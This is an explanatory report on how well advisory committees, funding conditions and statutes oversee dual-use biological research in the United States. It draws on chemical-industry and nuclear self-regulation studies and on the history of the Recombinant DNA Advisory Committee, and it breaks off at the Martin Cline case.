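# How well advisory self-governance works for dual-use research in biotechnology and other emerging technologies

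## What oversight bodies for dual-use research do, and what counts as success

In the United States, most rules on risky biological research are either advice or conditions of public funding, and privately funded research falls largely outside them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes this arrangement as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, meaning rules that scientists, institutions or companies set and apply to themselves. One federal programme carries legal penalties, but it covers only certain listed pathogens and toxins.

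Federal officials acknowledge this gap. A footnote to the newest federal policy on the subject, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), states that stopping the most dangerous experiments at every US organisation would take further legislation. Until Congress acts, much of the oversight depends on committees of scientists who can advise and on funders who can withhold money. The long-running argument over how well this works remains unresolved partly because people define an oversight body's success differently.

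### Accidents and misuse

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but its results or products could also cause serious harm. Read literally, this definition covers much of microbiology, since knowing how a germ causes disease helps vaccine designers and could also help someone who wants to make people ill. US officials have therefore used a narrower term, "dual use research of concern". The 2024 definition covered life-science research that one could reasonably expect to yield something others could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

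The related term "gain of function" refers to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen in nature all the time, so the term alone is a poor guide to danger. Since 2025, federal policy has used "dangerous gain-of-function research" for the part that worries officials. Under the July 2026 definition, a project meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and is also capable of causing serious harm to society.

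Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and buildings that keep a pathogen from accidentally infecting a technician or escaping the laboratory. Biosecurity is protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release, and it covers information as well as pathogens. One experiment can raise both concerns. In 2011 and 2012, a dispute broke out over studies of respiratory transmission of H5N1 bird flu funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) recounts that critics feared both that a deadly virus might escape and that publishing the results might create a security risk. Better containment addresses only the first concern, and a committee with expertise in containment may have little to offer on whether a paper should be published in full.

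### Four levels of oversight

Oversight of this research comes at four levels of force.

| Level | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Nobody formally | Colleagues and the institution's own safety staff | Damage to reputation, at most |
| Advisory body | Nobody; officials may decline the advice | The committee, on the questions that reach it | None |
| Funding condition | Institutions and scientists that take the money | The institution first, then the funder | Loss of funding, and of eligibility for a time |
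| Statute | Everyone who does what the law regulates, whoever pays | A government agency | Legal penalties, such as fines |

The main US statement of professional norms is a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, which NIH publishes with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It sets out four biosafety levels, from work on an open bench to containment for lethal agents that have no vaccine or treatment. Government staff write the manual, but it is advisory, and the institution doing the work chooses the level for each project in consultation with the lead scientist. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no national standards for designing, building or running a high-containment laboratory. The manual can become binding, though, because some federal agencies make following it a condition of certain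 grants.

An advisory body gives opinions but has no legal power to stop work or punish anyone. The best-known US example is the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which the White House established in 2005. Gerald Parker (2024), who wrote *Statement for the Record* for a Senate hearing after a long career in military and civilian biodefence, described it as a board that assists the government "upon request". A board that waits for questions has limited control over what it examines.

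Most of the system works through conditions on funding. The oldest example is the NIH Guidelines, which date from 1976 and cover research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. NIH (2026) describes them as "a term and condition of award". An institution that takes NIH money for such research must keep an institutional biosafety committee, an in-house panel that reviews the safety of its experiments, and must report serious accidents to NIH within thirty days, or immediately for certain exposures. The Guidelines can cover all such research at the institution, including projects NIH does not fund. Privately funded experiments are therefore often covered at a university but not at a company with no federal funds. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on all biohazards, which would cover much more research but still bind institutions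 only through their awards.

The penalties at this level can be heavy, but Parker told the senators that punitive funding restrictions are rare in practice. Under the July 2026 policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for life-science funding. Each award must also include a term that makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so violations can fall under the False Claims Act. For institutions that take no federal money, the U.S. Government "strongly encouraged" equivalent oversight and warned that neglecting it may affect future eligibility for funding and contracts. That warning gives officials some influence over companies that hope for federal contracts but very little over others.

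The Federal Select Agent Program is the only programme in the group with a statute behind it. It began in 1997, and Congress expanded it in 2002. A laboratory must register before it may hold select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds it. There were 68 select agents in August 2024. The 2022 register had 234 organisations and 8,516 people. Individuals go through federal background checks, and each organisation must write plans for biosafety, biosecurity and emergencies, which the agency in charge reviews and certifies. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) can investigate and fine violators.

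This has legal force, but only for agents on a list. A private laboratory that works with an unlisted pathogen has no duty to register, however novel its experiments. Sam Weiss Evans and colleagues objected in *Science* in 2020 that a list-based approach "assumes that we already know what to worry about", a line that the Congressional Research Service quotes.

### US policy from 2004 to 2026

The specific policies on dual-use biology go back a little over twenty years:

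- **2004:** A National Research Council committee, in what people now call the Fink report, named seven kinds of experiment that should not go ahead without a compelling justification and stringent oversight.
- **2012:** The White House issued a policy for federal review of dual-use research on 15 agents and toxins.
- **2014:** A companion policy gave research institutions their own part in that review.
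- **2017:** The White House recommended that departments add a higher-level review before funding work that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens.
- **2024:** A single policy merged the earlier three and widened the range of agents.
- **May 2025:** Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for agencies to suspend federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research through the terms of its funding.
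- **July 2026:** The current policy prohibited federal funding for such research and replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

The kinds of experiment that cause concern have changed less than their names. Parker found the categories in the 2024 policy much like those of the Fink report, and Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, observed that most of the seven categories of July 2026 already existed in 2004. The method of deciding which pathogens count has changed. Officials went from a list of 15 to a much longer list, and in 2026 to a definition based on risk, with no fixed list. Each of these policies from 2012 onwards works through federal funding.

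Policies of this kind are also easy to withdraw. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), institutions had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on May 6, 2025. The executive order came out on May 5. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than fourteen months. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, a subject that the July 2026 policy leaves to a working group of agencies. Federal funders then had 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. Late that month, Harvard Medical School's bulletin for researchers, *Immediate*, still listed NIH's requirements as pending and the projects NIH had flagged as on hold. The hold shows that a funder can stop work quickly, but settling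 which work may resume has taken far longer.

### Five measures of success

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant research that a rule or body reaches. The 2012 and 2014 policies were deliberately limited to 15 agents, so their coverage was narrow. The share is hard to calculate because nobody has a good count of all the relevant research. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, but it is unclear how much of that private research would fall under the federal definitions.

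*Detection* is whether overseers notice the risky projects within their reach. Under the 2017 framework, by Parker's count, funders referred only three projects to HHS for extra review between 2017 and 2019. The count may be low because few scientists proposed such work, or because nobody was looking hard for it. Parker thought a lack of guidance and resources might partly explain it. Disagreement over definitions makes detection even harder to measure. Some critics hold that the 2014 funding pause should have caught an NIH-funded coronavirus project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Others answer that the experiments did not meet the terms of the pause, and NIH reportedly agreed. The laboratory facts do not settle whether the system missed a risky project there, because the answer depends on how one interprets those terms.

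A body also needs *influence on decisions*, which means that someone acts differently because of its advice. Parker credits three of the NSABB's 12 reports with informing later federal policy. Influence on a particular experiment is harder to establish than influence on policy, because a funder who follows a committee's advice may have already intended to do the same thing.

*Compliance* is whether laboratories and government departments follow the rules and advice they are given. After the White House recommended the new reviews in 2017, HHS was the only department to set one up. The rarity of penalties is weak evidence that laboratories comply, because penalties would also be rare if nobody checked.

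Shortfalls at these four steps compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule reaches 75% of risky projects, reviewers spot 80% of those, their advice changes the plan in 80% of the cases they spot, and the scientists then keep to the new plan 80% of the time. Oversight has then made a difference to only about 38% of the risky projects (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each step succeeds at least three quarters of the time. Even excellent compliance is therefore weak evidence of success on its own, because it concerns only the projects that a rule reached.

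The fifth measure is *harm avoided*, meaning the accidental or deliberate outbreaks that oversight prevented. People care about it most, but hardly anyone can measure it.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that oversight works, partly because the feared events are rare. Suppose that the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic were 1% a year without oversight and 0.5% with it. (These figures are also invented.) The chance of twenty years without such a pandemic would be about 82% without oversight and 90% with it. Twenty quiet years would be likely either way, even though oversight in this example halves the annual risk. A clean record would have to last more than 450 years before it was ten times as likely with oversight as without it.

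Small accidents are more common and should be more informative, but the records are poor. A 2026 article by Chris Baraniuk in the *BMJ* describes laboratory leaks as "not uncommon", according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire. However, the Congressional Research Service found that reporting duties vary with the pathogen and the funder, that some incidents never become known outside the institution, and that no single repository collects the data. A laboratory that reports honestly will also look worse than one that keeps quiet. Even a complete count of spills and needle injuries would have little bearing on deliberate misuse.

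When a catastrophe does occur, its cause may stay in dispute. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 likely emerged from a laboratory or research-related accident. The minority considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible. Without agreement on the origin, nobody can count the pandemic as a failure of laboratory oversight or rule it out as one.

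Even if people agreed on the cause, they would still have to ask what would have happened without the oversight body. Some of its effects may go unrecorded, such as when a scientist drops an idea to avoid an unpleasant review. Other apparent successes may only move the danger elsewhere. Opponents of stricter rules argue that the research could go to countries with looser ones. An assessment would also have to count losses, for example if a committee holds up work that would have led to a vaccine.

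Some researchers doubt that a risk-benefit assessment can reliably settle whether gain-of-function work is worth its risks, because data are missing and people differ in how much risk they tolerate. Others reply, fairly, that analysts in other fields make such assessments with incomplete data all the time. A rough estimate may well be better than none for deciding whether to fund an experiment. It is less useful for judging oversight bodies, because estimating how many outbreaks they prevented requires assuming a rate of outbreaks without them, and nobody knows that rate.

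## Why self-governance without penalties might work or fail: theory and studies of other industries

Nobody can count the outbreaks that oversight prevented, so the case for or against advisory bodies has to rest partly on indirect evidence. Theory can help predict when people will follow rules that carry no penalty. Researchers can test these predictions in industries where failures are common enough to count, and have done so in most detail for American chemical plants.

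### Reasons to expect it to work

The scientists who run an experiment usually understand it better than any official. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a paper on chemical plants, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) list greater expertise and more efficient rule-making as the main benefits of self-regulation. Both should matter more in biology, where a law that names particular pathogens or techniques can soon be out of date.

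People may also cooperate more willingly with colleagues than with inspectors. Researchers who trust their institution's biosafety committee may tell it about a near miss that they would hide from an agency with the power to close their laboratory. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how a group can influence its members without formal penalties. It can embarrass members who lag behind, and members may gradually adopt its values or copy one another's methods. Copying works best when the safer method also benefits whoever adopts it.

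Members of a field also share a reputation. In polls that King and Lenox cite, only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry as a whole. A careful company therefore has a reason to press a careless one to improve. However, Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that each company also has less motive to be careful when the rest of the industry bears much of the damage from its failures. Poor performers can join a voluntary scheme to improve their image, and members can sign up without doing what the scheme requires.

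The pressure to self-regulate may also come late. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, found them only in industries that the public and government already distrusted or thought unsafe. A field with a good reputation has less reason to police itself, even if its work is dangerous.

### When advice changes a laboratory's choice

Suppose, using invented figures, that an experiment is worth $2 million to a laboratory, counting grants, papers and prestige, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an outbreak that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected public cost is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million, which is fifty times what the laboratory gains. The experiment should go ahead only if the rest of society can expect benefits of at least $98 million from the results.

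A laboratory that considers only its own losses will see this differently, since it can't lose more than it has. If an outbreak would destroy an institute worth $500 million, the institute's expected loss is only $50,000. Fear of the outbreak alone would stop the experiment only if the institute stood to lose $20 billion.

Advice against the experiment changes the laboratory's decision only if ignoring it would cost more than $2 million on average. If there is a 10% chance that anyone notices and acts, the loss of funding or reputation has to exceed $20 million. At a 1% chance, it has to exceed $200 million, which is more than most laboratories have at stake. The chance of being caught therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. An advisory committee has no funding to withdraw, so it relies on embarrassment, which requires other people to find out.

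The example is too pessimistic in some respects. Committees often ask for changes to a project rather than its cancellation. If better containment would cost $100,000, a 10% chance of losing a little over $1 million would justify the change. Scientists also care about other people, and a laboratory that valued each dollar of public loss at just over two cents of its own money would cancel the experiment without outside pressure.

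But even a completely selfless laboratory has to estimate the risk. In this example, ignoring any public benefit, the experiment breaks even when the chance of disaster is 1 in 500,000. Scientists who believe the chance is 1 in a million will calculate an expected cost of $1 million and go ahead. With so little data on such events, honest estimates could easily differ by a factor of two.

### One mistaken laboratory among ten

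Honest disagreement becomes more dangerous as the number of laboratories grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the public, and each separately estimates the action's value, with some random error. If the action is in fact harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates its value by enough, even if the group's average judgment is sound. If each of N people has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N.

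If ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful experiment, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If seven of them must follow a review that catches every such mistake, only the other three can still make it, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

These figures assume that one laboratory is enough to cause the harm, that all ten are equally prone to error, that their errors are independent, and that review stops every mistake at the seven laboratories it covers. The table shows results under other assumptions about the review and the laboratories outside it.

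| Review | Chance that at least one laboratory wrongly goes ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Seven laboratories, every mistake caught | 14% |
| Seven laboratories, 80% of mistakes caught | 20% |
| Seven laboratories, half of mistakes caught | 28% |
| All ten laboratories, 80% of mistakes caught | 10% |
| Seven laboratories, every mistake caught, but each of the other three has a 15% chance of error | 39% |

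In this model, reviewers who caught about 70% of mistakes at all ten laboratories would do as well as reviewers who caught every mistake at seven, so imperfect review of every laboratory can catch more mistakes than perfect review of most of them. The last row shows that if strict review drives risky projects or the keenest scientists to the three uncovered laboratories, and this triples the error rate there, almost all of the benefit disappears.

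It is also doubtful that laboratories judge independently, because scientists in one field read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. Shared judgment lowers the chance that at least one laboratory decides wrongly, but it also makes reviewing only some of them less useful. If all ten laboratories always judged alike, that chance would be 5% without review and still 5% with perfect review of seven, because whenever the seven were wrong, the other three would be too. If they judged alike half the time and independently the other half, the chance would be about 23% without review and about 10% with perfect review of seven.

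Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can each act alone should share information, demand a larger expected benefit before doing so, or defer to the group. In principle, none of these steps requires a regulator. They give the example of scientific journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information open to misuse. The agreement had no legal force but may have helped. An advisory body could play a similar role for experiments by giving well-meaning laboratories a common judgment to follow. The weakness is that the laboratory most confident in an experiment, which is the most likely to go ahead with it, is also the least likely to defer.

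The same arithmetic also counts against requiring many reviews. If a valuable experiment needs approval from three committees, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, about 14% of valuable experiments will be lost. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks who ignored their peers have done a great deal of good. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were probably too deferential, so some extra boldness was useful. They suspect that ignoring peers is more dangerous now that scientists win prizes for originality. The objection is a good reason not to require consensus for ordinary research, but it is much weaker for an experiment whose failure would be irreversible.

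### Can scientists judge misuse?

A committee of scientists might be the wrong judge of dual-use research even if every laboratory deferred to it. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argues this from the sociology of professions, writing about Germany. The main scientific bodies there had chosen self-governance over the national legislation that the German Ethics Council recommended. They planned, in part, to let research ethics committees, which normally protect the human subjects of medical studies, review dual-use projects as well.

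Sociologists distinguish a profession from an ordinary job partly by its code of ethics and its right to control its own affairs. Salloch argues that neither feature extends to biosecurity. A professional code governs members and punishes those who misbehave, but the people most likely to misuse research are outsiders, whom the profession can't discipline. The right of self-control rests on expert knowledge, so it should cover only what the profession's members know. Biologists can judge whether an experiment is sound, but they usually know little about terrorism or biological warfare, and security agencies may be unwilling to share intelligence with a university committee. Reviewers also belong to a system that rewards new results, which gives them an interest in letting research proceed.

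Salloch concludes that scientists should lead on education and advise colleagues, but that high-risk research also needs legal oversight. The argument is conceptual, and Salloch had only anecdotal evidence of how the German committees were handling such cases. It is also stronger for misuse than for accidents, because scientists do have most of the relevant expertise on accidents. A government could add security specialists to the committees, which would fix part of the knowledge gap without a new law. The conflict of interest would be harder to remove, and even a statutory regulator would probably have to hire some of the same scientists.

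The combination that Salloch favours resembles an older idea from the study of business regulation. In the 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that regulators should start with persuasion, then use warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a company does not respond. Most companies never face the heaviest penalties, but they cooperate more readily because those penalties exist. Scholars call this self-regulation in the shadow of the law. For the $2 million experiment, the law raises the expected cost of ignoring advice, even if the agency rarely has to act.

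If this is right, self-regulation without penalties or outside oversight should achieve little unless the rules happen to serve the members' own interests. It should work better where a regulator is watching.

### Responsible Care and pollution

The US chemical industry's main trade association started a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Member companies had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

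King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must report their emissions each year, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join, which fits the worry about poor performers seeking cover. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 a year on a scale where 1 is roughly the standard deviation among comparable plants. This small gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test was weak because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and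 more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. In the main company-level estimate, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss some of the programme's benefit.

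Companies choose whether to join the programme, and if those that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut, the programme will look worse than it is. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a better method to deal with this common problem. It used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should have no other effect on pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might push the whole company to join without directly changing emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

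They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting pollution by 4% a year. An earlier working paper on a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no reduction on average. It found increases of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, but only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the increase is uncertain, but nothing in these studies suggests that membership reduced pollution on average.

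### Accidents and the role of self-interest

A study of accidents by the same two economists had a much more favourable result. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

The programme may well have prevented accidents, but probably fewer than this estimate suggests. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, shows that members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, counting only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The large benefit appears only after a statistical adjustment for the kind of company that joined. This adjustment implies that members would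 have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Companies' financial interests can explain the difference between pollution and accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company gains from preventing accidents, because it avoids liability and insurance costs, and that managers can often do so cheaply by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Some of the chemicals in the inventory were also unregulated. This is what we would expect from the $2 million example, since a voluntary rule needs little enforcement when following it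 is already in the member's interest.

The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up.

The problem may have been the lack of an outside check. Li and colleagues recount that in 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about safety and environmental policies that members were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but when the campaign group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

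From 2005, every member had to have an independent auditor certify its management system. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. These results don't rule out a small benefit, especially for rare events such as serious accidents. Still, the audits seem to have added little on their own. Auditors could confirm that a company had procedures for reducing pollution, but the company still decided how much to reduce it.

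### Regulators in the background

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested the shadow-of-law idea more directly. They studied US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see when those that promised to regulate themselves went on to improve. Facilities kept their promises more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions.

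These findings complicate the simple version of the theory, in which more threat always brings more cooperation. A company that signs up under direct threat may mostly want to end the threat, while one that volunteers in a closely watched industry may intend to follow through. Volunteers may also have been more conscientious to begin with. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation worked least well at the facilities that most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

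The best-known success comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect its members' plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits this system with transforming nuclear safety.

INPO had a federal agency behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The two still work together, and jointly prepared the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

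Not everyone thinks the regulator deserves the credit. In the 1990s the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the commission had given in to the industry on safety. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, credits insurance instead. Under a federal liability law, each operator would have to help pay for a major accident at another operator's plant, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. Whether the pressure came from the regulator or from insurance, a plant that ignored INPO risked losing its ability to operate, so INPO is poor evidence for self-governance without penalties.

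It is also a single case with no comparison group, and a great deal else changed after Three Mile Island. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers can't easily separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes.

### How far laboratories resemble factories

A technician's infection closely resembles a factory accident, because the laboratory loses a worker's time, faces a possible lawsuit and can often reduce the risk by training people better. When a pathogen escapes into the community or someone publishes a dangerous method, the result is more like pollution, since most of the harm falls on people outside the laboratory. If the pattern from the chemical industry holds for laboratories, voluntary rules should protect staff better than they protect the public.

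The nuclear model looks harder to copy. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said nuclear operators were unusual because a single accident had transformed their industry and because they competed little with one another, used essentially the same technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. By contrast, biologists often race to publish first, biotechnology companies guard their methods, and a reviewer may be looking at an experiment that nobody has done before.

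Laboratories are also harder to observe than chemical plants. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because federal law makes plants report their emissions, and they warned that "in many industries, an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible." They thought that self-regulation needed informed outsiders who could expose or punish poor performance. King likewise concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, usually with impartial checks. Laboratory accident records are so poor that few outsiders could judge a laboratory's conduct.

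University scientists may nevertheless respond to advice better than chemical companies do. Many went into research partly to help people, and their careers depend on the opinion of colleagues who review their papers and grants. At a university that relies on federal money, a powerful funder also backs the biosafety committee, much as a regulator backs INPO in the nuclear industry. Companies that pay for their own research don't face that pressure from a funder, and commercial secrecy can shield them from the opinion of other scientists.

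Chemical plants are also subject to more federal regulation than privately funded biology laboratories. Every plant in these studies had to obey federal rules on pollution and workplace safety, whether or not its owner belonged to Responsible Care, so the studies measured what self-regulation added to existing law. Workplace safety law applies to privately funded laboratories too, but most federal rules on risky biology do not. The chemical studies can't show how companies would have behaved with so little regulation, though the results on pollution give little reason to expect they would have been more careful.

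## Case history: the recombinant DNA committee, 1974 to 2019

Genetic engineering began in the United States with no law written for it, so its history is a closer test of self-governance than the chemical industry's. It is also the most frequently cited success. Scientists paused their own experiments, agreed on safety rules and then resumed, and the disasters some had feared did not happen.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which helped write those rules, lasted from 1974 to 2019. It could only advise, but NIH could withhold money from laboratories that ignored the rules. For several years, no gene therapy trial at an NIH-funded institution could start without the committee's review and NIH's approval.

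### From a voluntary pause to a condition of funding

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. They first made it in 1972, and some soon worried that altered viruses might cause cancer. According to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), a seven-member committee of the National Academy of Sciences responded in July 1974 by asking scientists to defer certain risky experiments and asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee. Scientists voluntarily halted the work, and NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October.

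In February 1975, biologists met with lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Time's *Doomsday* reported that the scientists voted to continue the ban on the most worrying experiments and to press NIH to set safety levels for the rest. They also asked for "biological containment", which meant using strains of the bacterium *E. coli* so weak that they would die almost at once outside the laboratory. This precaution would work even if a technician made a mistake.

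NIH issued its Guidelines in June 1976. The RAC had proposed them, but they became binding because NIH's director made them a condition of grants. At first they bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to the scientists they funded. An institution that broke the rules could lose its NIH support. NIH could also require its prior approval for every recombinant DNA project there, as Patterson (2000), who ran the NIH office in charge of the Guidelines, told a Senate subcommittee. Universities therefore had a reason to monitor their scientists, since one person's carelessness could lead colleagues to lose their grants.

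Grant conditions did not bind companies that received no federal money, so NIH invited companies to register their projects and submit them for review. Many did, which is a good sign for voluntary cooperation, but the register left out companies that chose not to take part, so nobody can say what share of industrial research it covered.

### Why Congress did not pass a law

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, according to the law-journal article *Germ Line Gene Editing*. His 1975 bill for a commission to study advances like recombinant DNA failed.

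In 1977 Kennedy sponsored a much stronger bill. A federal commission would license and inspect laboratories, and violators could lose their licences and pay up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reports that six of the 11 commissioners would not be biologists.

Many researchers had asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules. But as the bills advanced, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*, some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe and lobbied against the strictest provisions. Paul Berg, the biochemist who had urged the 1974 pause, said in a television interview in March 1977 that it had been right at the time but that he did not know whether he would do it again, according to the magazine Distillations.

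Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House subcommittee paper from early 1978, weakens the case for reading the failure of the 1977 bills as support for self-governance. It reports that the congressional subcommittees, the White House, NIH and a clear majority of scientists all wanted the Guidelines to apply to private laboratories and to be enforceable there. In this account, the bills stalled because they contained too much administrative detail, which attracted many amendments. There was also a dispute over whether cities and states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. University administrators wanted federal law to override local rules, and environmental groups did not. Harvard withdrew its support from one House bill after an amendment softened its language on federal standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

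Zimmerman was promoting a new bill and may have played down the opposition to any law. The bill would have applied the containment rules to everyone for two years, with inspections and a $5,000 civil penalty meant for violators without federal grants. NIH's director endorsed it, but Congress did not pass it either. Officials had also considered enforcing the Guidelines under an existing law on communicable diseases. They thought this was legally possible but feared it would set a precedent for regulating other activities.

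### Cambridge's law for private laboratories

Unlike Congress, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, intervened in recombinant DNA research. In July 1976, while Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the work, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments requiring the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to hold off while a board of residents, most without scientific training, studied the question.

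The board heard 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. It required each institution to train all its laboratory staff and to submit a safety manual to a new city committee.

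When companies began to plan commercial manufacture, the council reconvened the board in 1980 and extended the rules the next year. Councillor Sandra Graham said, "You cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves" (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). Companies later had to apply for permits and accept site visits.

These rules did not stop Cambridge from becoming one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The historian Robin Scheffler argues in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that local regulation helped to keep companies there. Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them anyway, so the case is weak evidence that regulation is good for business, but it is better evidence that a biotechnology industry can thrive under a law that covers private laboratories.

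The ordinance also dealt with the worry that laws go out of date. It borrowed its technical standards from NIH. The later text, the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), treats changes to NIH's definition of recombinant DNA as approved if the city's health commissioner does not act on them within sixty days. Expert advisers could therefore keep updating the definition while the city enforced the law.

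### Martin Cline's experiments abroad

The first prominent test of the funding penalty came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, carried out the first gene transfer experiments on people, in Italy and Israel. According to the Institute of Medicine's timeline, he later faced censure for misleading regulators and could no longer receive NIH funding.

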